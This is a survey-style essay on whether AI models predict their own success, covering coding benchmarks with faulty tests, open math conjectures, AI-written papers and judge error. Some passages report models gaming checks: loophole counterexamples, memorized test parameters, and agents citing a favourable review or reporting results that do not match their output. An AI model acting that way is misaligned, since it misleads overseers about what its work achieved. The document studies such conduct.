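If the forecaster is well calibrated throughout, its average confidence should not drift upwards in this way. The share of tasks that the model will eventually solve is the same whether the forecast is made after the first call or the fiftieth, so decreases in confidence on some tasks should offset increases on others.

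Four of the ten models reasoned before acting, and they predicted their success no better than the other six. This makes it less likely that a lack of reasoning alone caused the poor forecasts in the first two experiments, though those experiments used different tasks.

Confidence falls during some kinds of long tasks. In the web-research tasks of *Last Step Matters* (2026), mean confidence fell from 77% halfway through to 65% at the end. The success rate was 31%, so the final estimates were still 34 points too high on average. Estimates from early in a run predicted failure poorly.

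### Tests that reject correct code

A measurement of overconfidence is only as reliable as the tests that decide whether an attempt succeeded. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in the tests or the problem description for 59.4% of them (about 82).

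In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests require implementation details that a correct fix doesn't need. For example, the tests for one problem from the tool pylint import a function named `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a working fix that names the function something else fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for things that aren't in the description. One problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single fault, but its tests cover three.

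These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model often failed. The 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500. The problems outside the audit are less of a concern, since o3 solved them consistently, so their tests must accept at least some correct fixes.

Suppose a model writes a correct fix for a share *r* of the tasks, and the tests reject a share *q* of those correct fixes. The recorded success rate is then *r*(1 − *q*). If mean confidence is *c*,

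measured overconfidence = *c* − *r*(1 − *q*) = (*c* − *r*) + *qr*

The term *c* − *r* is the model's real overconfidence, and *qr* comes from the tests. A model that predicts 80% and actually fixes 80% of the faults is not overconfident, but with *q* at 16.4% it appears overconfident by 13 points.

Tests that reject correct fixes also lower measured discrimination. Suppose this model correctly fixes 400 of 500 faults, and its confidence distinguishes correct from incorrect fixes with an AUROC of 0.80. If the tests reject 66 of the correct fixes, there are 166 recorded failures, 66 of which have the high confidence typical of correct work. A recorded success has higher confidence than one of those 66 only half the time, so the measured AUROC is (100 × 0.80 + 66 × 0.50) / 166, or 0.68.

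The wording of the third experiment makes this problem more serious, because Barkan and colleagues asked the models how likely they were to resolve the issue but scored them by whether the code passed the hidden tests. A model that correctly predicted it would resolve the issue could still count as overconfident if its code failed those tests.

Faulty tests might make Sonnet look more overconfident as it works, even if its estimates are improving. Suppose its mean confidence rises from 70% to 80% during the work, and it fixes 80% of the bugs, but the tests accept its fixes for only 67% of them. Measured overconfidence would grow from 3 to 13 percentage points, although the first estimate was too low and the last was exactly right. The study came out before the audit, and its averages cannot rule this out.

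The real effect is probably smaller than in these examples. Some problems with faulty tests are very hard to pass rather than impossible, and some of the published solutions were in the models' training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter required by the tests, which it appeared to have memorized from the software's release notes. Such memorization raises the recorded success rate and makes a model look less overconfident.

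The audit did not cover BigCodeBench. If that benchmark has similar faults, they are probably concentrated among the 193 tasks that every model failed. A model that predicted success on one of those tasks may have written correct code that was wrongly marked as a failure.

### Newer agents

The most detailed results on newer agents come from *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* by Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026). They gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark in which a typical solution changes about 100 lines across four files. A separate copy of each model estimated its success. Before the attempt, the copy could read the project's files but not run any code. After the attempt, it reviewed the finished patch (the proposed change to the code), either with a neutral prompt or with instructions to look for bugs first.

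| Model and success rate | Measure | Before the attempt | After, neutral review | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Overconfidence | +35 points | +39 | +26 |
| | AUROC | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Overconfidence | +77 points | +55 | +40 |
| | AUROC | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Overconfidence | +37 points | +34 | +20 |
| | AUROC | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

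Gemini 3 Pro's advance estimates averaged 99%, so it gave nearly the same high estimate for every task. The other two models were somewhat better at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail, but still did so poorly.

Estimates made before the attempt had a higher AUROC than the neutral review in all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. To solve one task, a model would have needed the exact name of a browser setting.

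Before the attempt, the estimated chance of success on that task was 45%, with the missing name as the main risk. After seeing a patch that looked sound, the reviewer estimated 82%, but the patch failed. The statistics are less decisive than this example. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 95% interval is 0.49 to 0.78 before the attempt and 0.42 to 0.67 after it, so the safer conclusion is that seeing the finished work helped little, if at all.

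Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence in every model. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 11 points on patches that passed and 12 points on patches that failed, so it became less confident overall but hardly any better at telling the two apart. Claude Opus 4.5 lowered its estimates by 8 points on patches that passed and 16 on those that failed. It may have become better at telling them apart, but this would need to be confirmed in a larger sample (p = .09).

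Kaddour and colleagues also had the second copy assess unfinished work. Its confidence fell as the work went on, whereas the Sonnet models' confidence rose. Claude Opus 4.5's mean estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at halfway and 17% at three quarters. By then the model was underconfident by 10 points, with an AUROC of only 0.52, and its estimates had fallen slightly more on the runs that succeeded. The set-up may explain the difference from the Sonnet results, since these estimates came from an observer whose prompt mentioned signs of confusion, while Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the work.

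SWE-bench Pro has faulty tests as well. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026 as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but later withdrew the recommendation after finding that roughly 30% of its tasks were flawed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. If the tests for those tasks rejected every correct fix, and the models wrote correct fixes for them as often as for the other tasks, the true success rates would be 50% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 31% for Gemini 3 Pro and 39% for Claude Opus 4.5. Overconfidence before the attempt would shrink to 20, 68 and 25 points. Faulty tests could explain a good part of the gap for GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, but little of it for Gemini 3 Pro.

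Later agents are still too optimistic. *Blind Spots* (2026) found that every model was overconfident before attempting command-line tasks, and that small models were more overconfident than large ones. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, each model read the log of its own run and forecast its score on hidden test cases. Every model's mean forecast was too high, by 13 points (Beam 1.0) to 40 points (Gemini 4 Argon). The prompt included a note that the hidden cases differed from the ones available during development, and a request to name the main risk. Where the two sets differed by design, the models still expected only 27% of the actual drop in score.

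Agents can write their own tests, but these predict poorly whether the code will pass the hidden tests. *FeatureArc* (2026) had agents add features to a program in stages and compared attempts at the same stage. Attempts that ended with the agent's own tests passing went on to pass the hidden tests 52.9% of the time, compared with 47.9% for attempts that ended with a failing test. Even when the agent's tests addressed every stated requirement, 45% of the stages failed.

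The result of the previous stage was far more informative. When an agent's own tests passed, the stage failed the hidden tests 28.7% of the time after a successful stage and 75.5% of the time after a failed one. Agents often continued without noticing the earlier failure, so they lacked the feedback most useful for predicting the next result.

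## Open mathematical conjectures: a model forecasts what it can prove

Faulty unit tests make it hard to say how overconfident a model is about its code. Mathematics allows a stricter check, because a computer can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, used this check to test a model's advance estimates in research mathematics. They asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 open conjectures (statements nobody has proved or disproved) that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving in one or two focused sessions. All came from geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes and spaces. Half had to be little known and half moderately well known.

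On 12 August 2026, the model stated a probability of success for each conjecture. It then worked on the conjectures until 1 September, using web search, calculation software and several copies of itself running in parallel. A proof or a counterexample counted as success.

### From 100 conjectures to 87

Some conjectures on the list were already solved or badly worded. The model had solved two while preparing the list, and other people had already published solutions to six more, five of which the model listed as open. Another five were badly worded. Three of these had no true-or-false answer, and the other two contained a loophole that the model used. One of the two concerns an equation with an adjustable number *a*, and the wording allowed *a* = 0, which turns the equation into 0 = 0. That is always true, so a counterexample was easy to find, but it did not answer the question mathematicians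 had in mind.

| Conjectures counted | Number | Solved | Mean forecast | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 100 | 13 | 62.4% | 0.709 |
| Still open on 12 August | 92 | 11 | 61.5% | 0.660 |
| The same, with the two loophole answers as failures | 92 | 9 | 61.5% | 0.718 |
| Main analysis, without the five badly worded items | 87 | 9 | 61.7% | 0.714 |

According to the study's abstract, the 13 exclusions came before the model started work. In the main text, however, the model works on all 100, and the two loophole answers must have been rejected after the model gave them. Exclusions made after the results are in can bias a study. Here they barely affect overconfidence, which is between 49 and 52 points in every row, but AUROC rises from 0.660 to 0.718 when the loophole answers count as failures.

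### What the Lean certificates assume

Khaitan and colleagues accepted a claimed solution only after a separate copy of the model had checked it. They also provide a certificate for each solution in Lean, a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the standard axioms and the theorem's stated hypotheses.

Many certificates take a known geometric result as a hypothesis and prove the rest, because Lean's library of existing mathematics lacks much of the theory that geometric analysts use. For two linked conjectures about magnetic fields, for example, Lean verified the argument that starts from a compactness lemma, but not the lemma itself. Khaitan and colleagues mark none of the nine counted solutions as free of geometric assumptions. They do mark the two loophole answers that way, so the most complete certificates in the table of results are for answers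 that don't address the intended questions.

Lean also cannot check whether a formal statement means the same as the original conjecture. Khaitan and colleagues had one model translate each formal statement back into English and another compare the translation with the source. The comparison caught two mistakes in earlier drafts, including a missing condition.

None of this makes the model look more overconfident than it was. If one of the nine solutions turned out to be flawed, the success rate would fall and the overconfidence would grow. The opposite mistake, rejecting a correct solution, is unlikely to be common, because the model ended with only partial progress on 75 of its 78 failures. (Other people solved the remaining three after the forecasts.)

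### A useful order at the wrong level

If the forecasts had been accurate, the model would have solved about 54 of the 87 conjectures. It solved nine, or 10.3%.

| Forecast | Conjectures | Mean forecast | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

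The forecasts are too high in every band, so no errors cancel out, and the expected calibration error and mean overconfidence are both 51 points.

Khaitan and colleagues also report a *Brier score*, which derives from a method Brier (1950) proposed for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the attempt succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.351, so its forecasts were worse than saying 50% every time.

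Yet the forecasts ranked the conjectures somewhat better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures that it rated at 75% or more (23.5%), and 5 of the other 70 (7.1%). Its mean forecast was 79% in the higher group and 57% in the lower one. The 22-point difference in forecasts was fairly close to the 16-point difference in success rates, but the mean forecast was 50 points or more too high in both groups.

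Subtracting 51 points from every forecast would lower the Brier score from 0.351 to about 0.087. Forecasting the overall success rate of 10.3% for every conjecture would give a score of 0.093. Nearly all the improvement therefore comes from correcting the average forecast, and the model's ability to tell which conjectures it is more likely to prove adds only a little.

Even that ability is uncertain, because nine successes are very few. If they were spread at random among the 87 conjectures, four or more would fall in the group of 17 about 7% of the time. The successes were also not independent, since one argument settled two conjectures and another settled three, leaving about six separate arguments behind the nine solutions. When Khaitan and colleagues accounted for related problems, the 95% interval for AUROC ran from 0.407 to 0.906, which includes 0.5, the value for guessing. Eight of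 the nine successes were in the lesser-known half of the conjectures, and the one in the better-known half had a forecast of 50%, the lowest on the list.

### Choosing problems by one's own estimate

The model made forecasts only for conjectures it had picked as promising. This selection alone can produce overconfidence, even in a forecaster whose estimates are right on average.

In a hypothetical set of 300 conjectures, a model has a 40% chance of solving each one. Its estimates are noisy, at 60% for 100 of them, 40% for another 100 and 20% for the rest. The mean estimate is 40%, so there is no overall bias. If the model lists only the conjectures it rates at 50% or more, the list will contain the 100 it rated at 60%, of which it will solve about 40. It is overconfident by 20 percentage points on this list because the cutoff keeps only the estimates that happened to be too high and excludes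 those that were too low.

*The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes this effect for any uncertain option chosen because its estimate exceeds a threshold. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows the same effect for choosing the option with the highest estimate, and proposes avoiding it by adjusting each estimate for its unreliability before choosing. In the example, correctly adjusting for noise would move all the model's estimates to 40%, and it would list nothing. Noise therefore guarantees overestimation only when the forecaster uses its raw estimates without adjusting them.

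The effect can be much larger when success is rare. Suppose the real chance is 10% for every conjecture, and the model estimates 60% for one in six and 0% for the others. Its mean estimate is still correct, but it overestimates its chance of proving each conjecture on its list by 50 points. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports a related result: when systems test changes to themselves and keep those that appear to help, the overestimate grows if most changes are harmful.

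So selection could in principle account for the whole 51-point gap, but only if the estimates contained almost no information about individual conjectures, and the ranking suggests that they contained some. Models are also overconfident about coding tasks that researchers chose for them. Selection and a general tendency to overestimate probably both contributed, but how much each did cannot be determined from the study.

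A second forecast would have helped to separate them. In the experiments in *From Noise to Bias*, people forecast demand for new products and chose which to launch. Their errors averaged out over all the products, but their forecasts were too high for those they launched, and a second person's independent forecast greatly reduced this overestimation. A fresh copy of the model could have rated the 100 conjectures again, with permission to go below 50%. This would remove only the noise that differs between copies, not misjudgements they share.

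*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) drew its problems at random, giving GPT models 200 conjectures sampled from recent mathematics papers. Another GPT model had first scored how likely each conjecture was to be solved soon. The mean score was 0.34 for conjectures with a claimed proof and 0.26 for those left unresolved, with much overlap between the two groups. These scores were not the solver's forecasts of its own success, and they give little evidence of whether the scorer was too optimistic or too pessimistic overall, because no experts verified the solutions. Some of the claimed counterexamples also used loopholes like those above, such as a graph with a single point.

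### How much effort the forecast assumes

A model's chance of solving a conjecture depends on how long it may try, so a forecast of 60% is incomplete without a budget. Adamczewski (2026) measured the effect of spending in *OEIS Open* on 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, using Lean to check the results. The share solved rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending, with no clear plateau at $200 per conjecture.

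Khaitan and colleagues asked the model to forecast its success in one or two focused sessions, but it worked on the list for almost three weeks, and they do not report how much effort went into each conjecture. Extra effort would normally raise the success rate, so it does not explain why the forecasts were too high. However, it could have made the ranking look more accurate if the model spent more time on conjectures it had rated highly, because it would have solved more of them for that reason alone.

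The results also come from one model and one field, and they include no forecasts below 50%. They therefore don't show whether the model would have failed more often on conjectures it rated at 20%, or whether its ranking would look better over the full range.

### A reduction mistaken for a proof

Khaitan and colleagues found that high confidence often went with a plausible *reduction*, an argument that replaces the original question with one that looks easier. The model gave 85% to a conjecture that a surface shaped like a soap film stretched between two rings can be deformed in exactly four independent ways that shrink its area. The model showed that this would follow if two explicit quantities have the right signs, and Lean verified the reduction. But the model could not prove that they do, so the conjecture is still open. The highest forecast among the 87 conjectures, 90%, was for another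 exact count of this kind, and that attempt also ended in inequalities that the model could not prove.

Such a mistake could produce a forecast that is far too high. The chance of a proof is the chance that the reduction works multiplied by the chance of finishing what is left. If the reduction has an 85% chance and the last step 12%, the chance of a proof is about 10%, but a forecaster who considers only the reduction will say 85%. We can only guess whether the model's forecasts arose this way, because Khaitan and colleagues did not collect separate estimates for the two stages.

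Failed attempts can look close to success even to a careful reader. Jenne and colleagues found a median of between five and eight theorems and smaller results with proofs per unresolved attempt, depending on the round. These attempts seemed close to a solution, but neither the number of results nor the length of the text predicted whether the next round would succeed, and some later attempts identified errors in earlier ones. Mathematicians who worked with models in 2025 had similar experiences. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) cites one project in which about 80% of ChatGPT's many arguments were wrong, and another in which GPT-5 skipped details that took days to fill in.

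### Easy to check, hard to predict

A proof checker, like a unit test, can check only finished work, but a model forecasting its success must estimate whether it will find a proof at all. The model solved nine of the 87 conjectures. All 87 were marked by the same procedure, so the model could not use checkability to predict which ones it would solve.

Long multiplication is also easy to check, but its outcome is much easier to predict because a known method always leads to the answer. The model had no such method for an open conjecture. Adamczewski uses the term "generator-verifier gap" for problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. In such problems, a model's confidence that it can check a solution is little evidence that it will find one.

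Feedback could correct much of the error. If the model had learned from earlier lists that it solves about one in ten of the conjectures it picks, it could have lowered its forecasts by 50 points without understanding any conjecture better. A reliable check on proofs also makes a poor forecast less harmful, because a failed attempt wastes computing time but does not leave anyone with a false theorem. If the model spent the same effort on each conjecture, a mathematician who started with the 17 it rated highest would have needed about four attempts per solution, compared with 14 for the rest.

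## Open-ended work: self-ratings where no answer key exists

A proof checker gives the same result whoever runs it, but no such tool exists for essays, short stories, research plans or advice, because their success depends on someone's judgement. To find out whether models predict their own success better in checkable fields, researchers would have to compare those fields with open-ended work.

Many studies call a question "open-ended" if the model answers it in its own words instead of choosing from a list, even when only one answer is correct, as with "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models put more confidence in an answer presented as their own. Its tests include a version of MMLU that is open-ended in this sense. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues had 12 models rate themselves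 on 38 tasks, including moral questions and recognising emotions, but scored every response as correct or incorrect. Such studies cover more subjects, but they don't test self-ratings on work that needs a judge to assess its quality.

### Agents that review their own papers

The closest tests of self-rating on judged work involve AI agents that write research papers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agent had five days (later extended to six) and $3,000 to spend on the model. It could send its drafts to a subagent, which saw only the finished PDF and a conference review form. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's versions.

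The self-reviews never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. At the first deadline, both agents reported a self-review of "Weak Reject". On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the human reviewers gave one paper 2 and the other 1, so the self-reviews were a step or two too lenient but correctly recommended rejection. The self-reviews also raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers. One human reviewer complained that the character traits in an experiment looked "hand-picked", the same word the self-review had used.

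This is weak evidence against the idea that models always overrate their own work. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher. The subagent was also told to act as a referee, and Kaddour and colleagues found that telling a model to look for bugs lowers its estimates for both good and bad patches. The agents that wrote the papers were less strict. An outside AI reviewer had recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports even though their other reviewers disagreed.

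A larger experiment gives less information about self-ratings. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents (Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code) write 117 computer science papers. Each agent then reviewed all 117, including its own, with access to the code and logs. A separate AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, between its averages for human papers that a major conference had rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59). The three agents' scores were 0.42 to 0.86 points lower than the separate reviewer's, depending on which agent wrote the paper.

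Human inspectors found that reported results did not match the experimental output in 77% of Kimi Code's papers and 5% of Codex's, which shows why access to the files matters. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference. But the inspectors checked integrity and did not score overall quality, so their work does not provide a correlation between an agent's rating of its own paper and an independent human score.

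*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) used the AI Scientist's own automated reviewer to rate papers the system had written. On human papers, this reviewer agreed with people's assessments about as well as people agree with one another. It rated the AI Scientist's papers written with recent models as close to borderline for a conference workshop, which is an easier standard than the main conference. One of three papers by a version of the AI Scientist scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop, which gives the rating some outside support, but three papers are far too few to measure bias.

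### Favouring machines, or favouring oneself

A model that rates its own essay highly may rate other people's work highly too. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found that AI reviewers gave conference papers mean scores of 7.3 (GPT) and 6.1 (Claude), while human reviewers gave 4.3. The AI scores correlated at .49 with each other but only .15 with the human scores. Human scores predicted acceptance better (AUROC 0.822, against 0.710 for AI scores), partly because conferences base their decisions on human reviews.

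Models can also rate work too harshly. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), only 3 of 300 story plots counted as creative by a model's ratings, although 150 were creative by the human standard. Whether a model seems generous therefore depends partly on the task and on where the researcher sets the pass mark.

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) tested for a preference for machine writing. They collected 100 stories by people and 100 by five models, and removed all signs of authorship. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, as did 115 people, with about two people per story.

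| Quality | People: human / AI stories | Llama: human / AI stories |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 / 3.50 | 4.42 / 4.97 |
| Novelty | 3.03 / 3.18 | 4.20 / 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 / 3.54 | 4.86 / 5.00 |
| Value | 2.90 / 3.08 | 4.65 / 5.00 |
| Overall creativity | 3.16 / 3.27 | 4.90 / 5.00 |

Llama favoured the AI stories more than people did on nine of the 11 qualities. The exceptions were elaboration and overall creativity, where it scored human stories so high that there was little room for a gap. It gave every AI story a 5 for creativity, so those ratings could not separate the better stories from the worse.

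Llama wrote none of the stories, so the result shows a preference for machine writing in general, not self-preference, as Tutone and colleagues call it. The human ratings also have a weakness. About 91% of the raters were native Italian speakers who could choose to read the stories in Italian, and Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human-written ones. Some raters may therefore have compared one machine's prose with another's, which could hide a preference for human writing.

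A model may prefer its own work because that work really is better, so a study of self-preference has to account for this. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) asked models to choose between their own summary of a text and another model's. Judges from other model families compared the same pairs, and people checked 283 of the judges' decisions. A choice counted as unjustified self-preference if the model picked its own summary but the outside judges preferred the other. Models told which summary was theirs still favoured it after this correction. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracted an independent reference score from the score a model gave its own response, and found less bias in larger models.

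This is the strongest evidence that models favour their own output, but it reveals little about how their ratings compare with people's. If the outside judges are also models and share a preference for machine prose, the comparison won't detect that preference. A model could therefore show no self-preference on such a test and still rate its own essay much higher than human readers would.

### No one seems to ask for a probability

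No one appears to have run an experiment in which a model states the probability that independent judges will approve its own essay, story or research plan. Self-reviews and quality scores do not provide this probability, since a creativity score of 5 could mean a 95% chance of pleasing one editor and a 20% chance of pleasing another. Researchers therefore cannot calculate overconfidence on open-ended work as they do for code and conjectures, and the claim that models judge themselves better in checkable fields than on open-ended work remains untested by this measure.

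The closest substitute for self-rating is marking, where a model grades someone else's work and rates its confidence in the mark. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT marked 153 assignments and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model gave nearly the same rating every time. Claude's ratings averaged 60.1, GPT's 76.5 and Gemini's 87.9, with standard deviations of only 3 to 5.4 points. Claude's confidence was unrelated to the size of the error in its mark, while Gemini and GPT were slightly more confident when the error was larger (correlations of .049 and .113, respectively).

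These models behave almost like the imaginary speaker who always says 95%. Unreliable human grading could weaken the correlation between confidence and error, but it could not cause a model to keep giving the same confidence rating.

*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) found a more favourable result for stated confidence, which was better calibrated than the alternatives tested. Its expected calibration error was 19.7 points for smaller models and 14.2 for larger ones. The two studies need not conflict, because a model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its successes from its failures.

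*PRAIB* (2026) reports that AI reviewers of research papers state more confidence than the typical human reviewer of the same paper. It calls this overconfidence, but the comparison doesn't show whether the models' reviews deserved less confidence than the people's.

### When the judge is wrong

Even if researchers did collect probabilities, they would need a reliable verdict to compare them with. Human judges of open-ended work often disagree:

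- When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, according to Kirgis and colleagues. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun.
- *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites a correlation of about .41 between human reviewers' scores.
- Experts applying a set of creative-writing tests reached an agreement of .41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, according to *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026).
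- In *GDPval* (2025), experts who compared pieces of professional work in their own occupation agreed 71% of the time.

Suppose a model truly succeeds 90% of the time and says 90%, but the judge reaches the wrong verdict in 20% of cases. The judge passes 80% of the good work and 20% of the bad, so the measured success rate is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The model seems overconfident by 16 points, although its estimate was exactly right. If it had written code marked by a faultless test, its measured overconfidence would have been zero. A researcher comparing the two fields would conclude that the model predicts its success accurately in coding and overestimates it in essays, even though only the marking differs.

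More generally, if the true success rate is *s* and the judge errs with probability *e*, then

measured success = *s*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *s*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*s*

With *e* at 20%, every measured rate moves towards 50%:

| True success and stated confidence | Measured success | Apparent overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | +16 points |
| 70% | 62% | +8 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 30% | 38% | −8 points |
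| 10% | 26% | −16 points |

A perfectly calibrated model would thus look overconfident on easy work and underconfident on hard work, the reverse of the hard-easy effect. On hard tasks, a judge's mistakes can also hide real overconfidence. If such a judge had marked the 87 conjectures of Khaitan and colleagues, the recorded success rate would have been about 26% instead of 10%, and the measured overconfidence would have shrunk from 51 points to 35. The faulty unit tests in SWE-bench Verified mostly err by rejecting correct code, whereas a fallible judge also passes bad work.

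The judge's mistakes also make discrimination look worse. For example, a model might produce 100 pieces of work, 90 of them good, with confidence ratings that separate good from bad with an AUROC of 0.80. If the judge rejects 26 pieces, 18 of them good, and its mistakes are random, the measured AUROC is 0.58, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing.

An error rate of 20% is realistic. If each comparison in *GDPval* has a right answer and the experts err independently, two experts who are each wrong 17.6% of the time would agree 71% of the time (0.824² + 0.176² = 0.71). A majority vote of three independent judges would reduce a 20% error rate to about 10%, which would reduce the apparent overconfidence in the first example from 16 points to 8. But extra judges don't help if they all make the same mistake, such as rewarding polished prose.

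Whether the model was overconfident also depends on what it was asked to predict. If it was asked whether the essay is good, 90% was the right answer and the error lies with the judge. The right answer was 74% if it was asked whether this judge would approve the essay, and the model was then overconfident because its estimate didn't account for the judge's unreliability. For work such as fiction, which may have no standard beyond what readers think, only the second question has a clear answer.

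### Rating one's skill from a description

A user could ask the model how good it is at a kind of work, such as writing essays, instead of asking about one essay. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) tested ratings of this sort. Its tasks have known outcomes, so a judge's mistakes don't affect the results, but they can't show how such ratings would work for essays.

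The tasks came from 31 tables of data on subjects such as medicine, finance and transport. Each row described one case, such as a critically ill patient, and the model gave the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as death in hospital. Its predictions were "zero-shot", meaning that it saw no solved examples first. Ren and colleagues created another 285 tasks by hiding a different column and asking the model to predict it from the rest, for 316 in all. They scored each task by AUC, the same statistic as AUROC, here applied to the model's predictions about the cases in the tables.

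For the 31 original tasks, four models also predicted their own AUC or rated their confidence on a scale after reading only a description of the data and the outcome. In the three smaller models, these ratings were unrelated to performance. GPT-4o's ratings were somewhat related to its performance, but the spread of its predictions across the rows was a better guide, accounting for about 60% of the differences in AUC. A model that gave every case a similar probability usually performed badly. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and the most capable one rated itself most accurately, so newer models might do better.

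Subject expertise explained surprisingly little of the variation in AUC. For GPT-4o-mini, differences between tables accounted for only 19% of it, and differences between tasks from the same table accounted for the other 81%. In many tables, it predicted some columns very well and did worse than chance on others.

Part of the reason is that some columns are hard for anyone to predict. Ren and colleagues adjusted for this by dividing each score by that of XGBoost, a standard program trained on solved examples. The share of variation between tables then rose to 53%, so the model did have stronger and weaker subjects. But a user with no solved examples cannot make that adjustment, and even with it, nearly half of the variation remained within tables. Broad subject labels are no more reliable. GPT-4o had an AUC of 0.92 at predicting which critically ill patients would die in hospital, but 0.49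 at predicting which diabetic patients would be readmitted within 30 days. A single rating of its skill in medicine would have been badly wrong for at least one of these tasks.

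## Lifespan estimates: a controlled test of the hard-easy effect

To test whether confidence adjusts to difficulty, researchers usually measure difficulty by success rates, which depend on imperfect tests and judges. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem with a task whose exact chance of success they could calculate, and which they could make harder or easier by changing one number in the question. They gave 11 models this task and five ordinary question sets, and they preregistered the study, committing to an analysis plan in advance.

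### Logic puzzles and reading tests

Five of the models were marketed as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying. Michael and colleagues call the other six "chat models." In most of the sets, a model wrote a short explanation, chose an answer and gave the probability that the answer was right, so these are after-the-fact estimates. For HaluEval, the researchers instead supplied an answer, told the model it was its own, and asked only for a probability. About half of the supplied answers were deliberately false.

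Michael and colleagues report an overall confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. The gap varied widely between sets, as these averages of their results for individual models show:

| Question set | Mean confidence | Right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam | 84.0% | 58.6% | +25 points |
| HaluEval, judging a supplied answer | 68.9% | 52.1% | +17 |
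| BoolQ, true-or-false trivia | 92.4% | 82.0% | +10 |
| LifeEval, the new task | 60.6% | 53.4% | +7 |
| SciQ, science trivia | 91.0% | 96.2% | −5 |
| Reading questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam | 82.0% | 94.4% | −12 |

(These averages don't reproduce the overall figures. They come to about 80% confidence and 73% accuracy if every set counts equally, and 81% and 72% if every question does. The gap is between 7 and 9 points in each case.)

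Models judged themselves least accurately on the logic puzzles, the most formal task in the table. Each puzzle can be solved from a few stated rules, whereas a reading question requires some interpretation. This result is the opposite of what one would expect if models judged themselves more accurately in formal fields. However, the puzzles were also much harder for most of the models, so difficulty could explain the whole result.

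The results for individual models support that explanation. The four models that solved 95% to 97% of the puzzles were underconfident by 2 points on average, while the seven that solved 29% to 45% were overconfident by 41. All 11 models had the same puzzles, so the puzzles' formal character cannot explain the difference.

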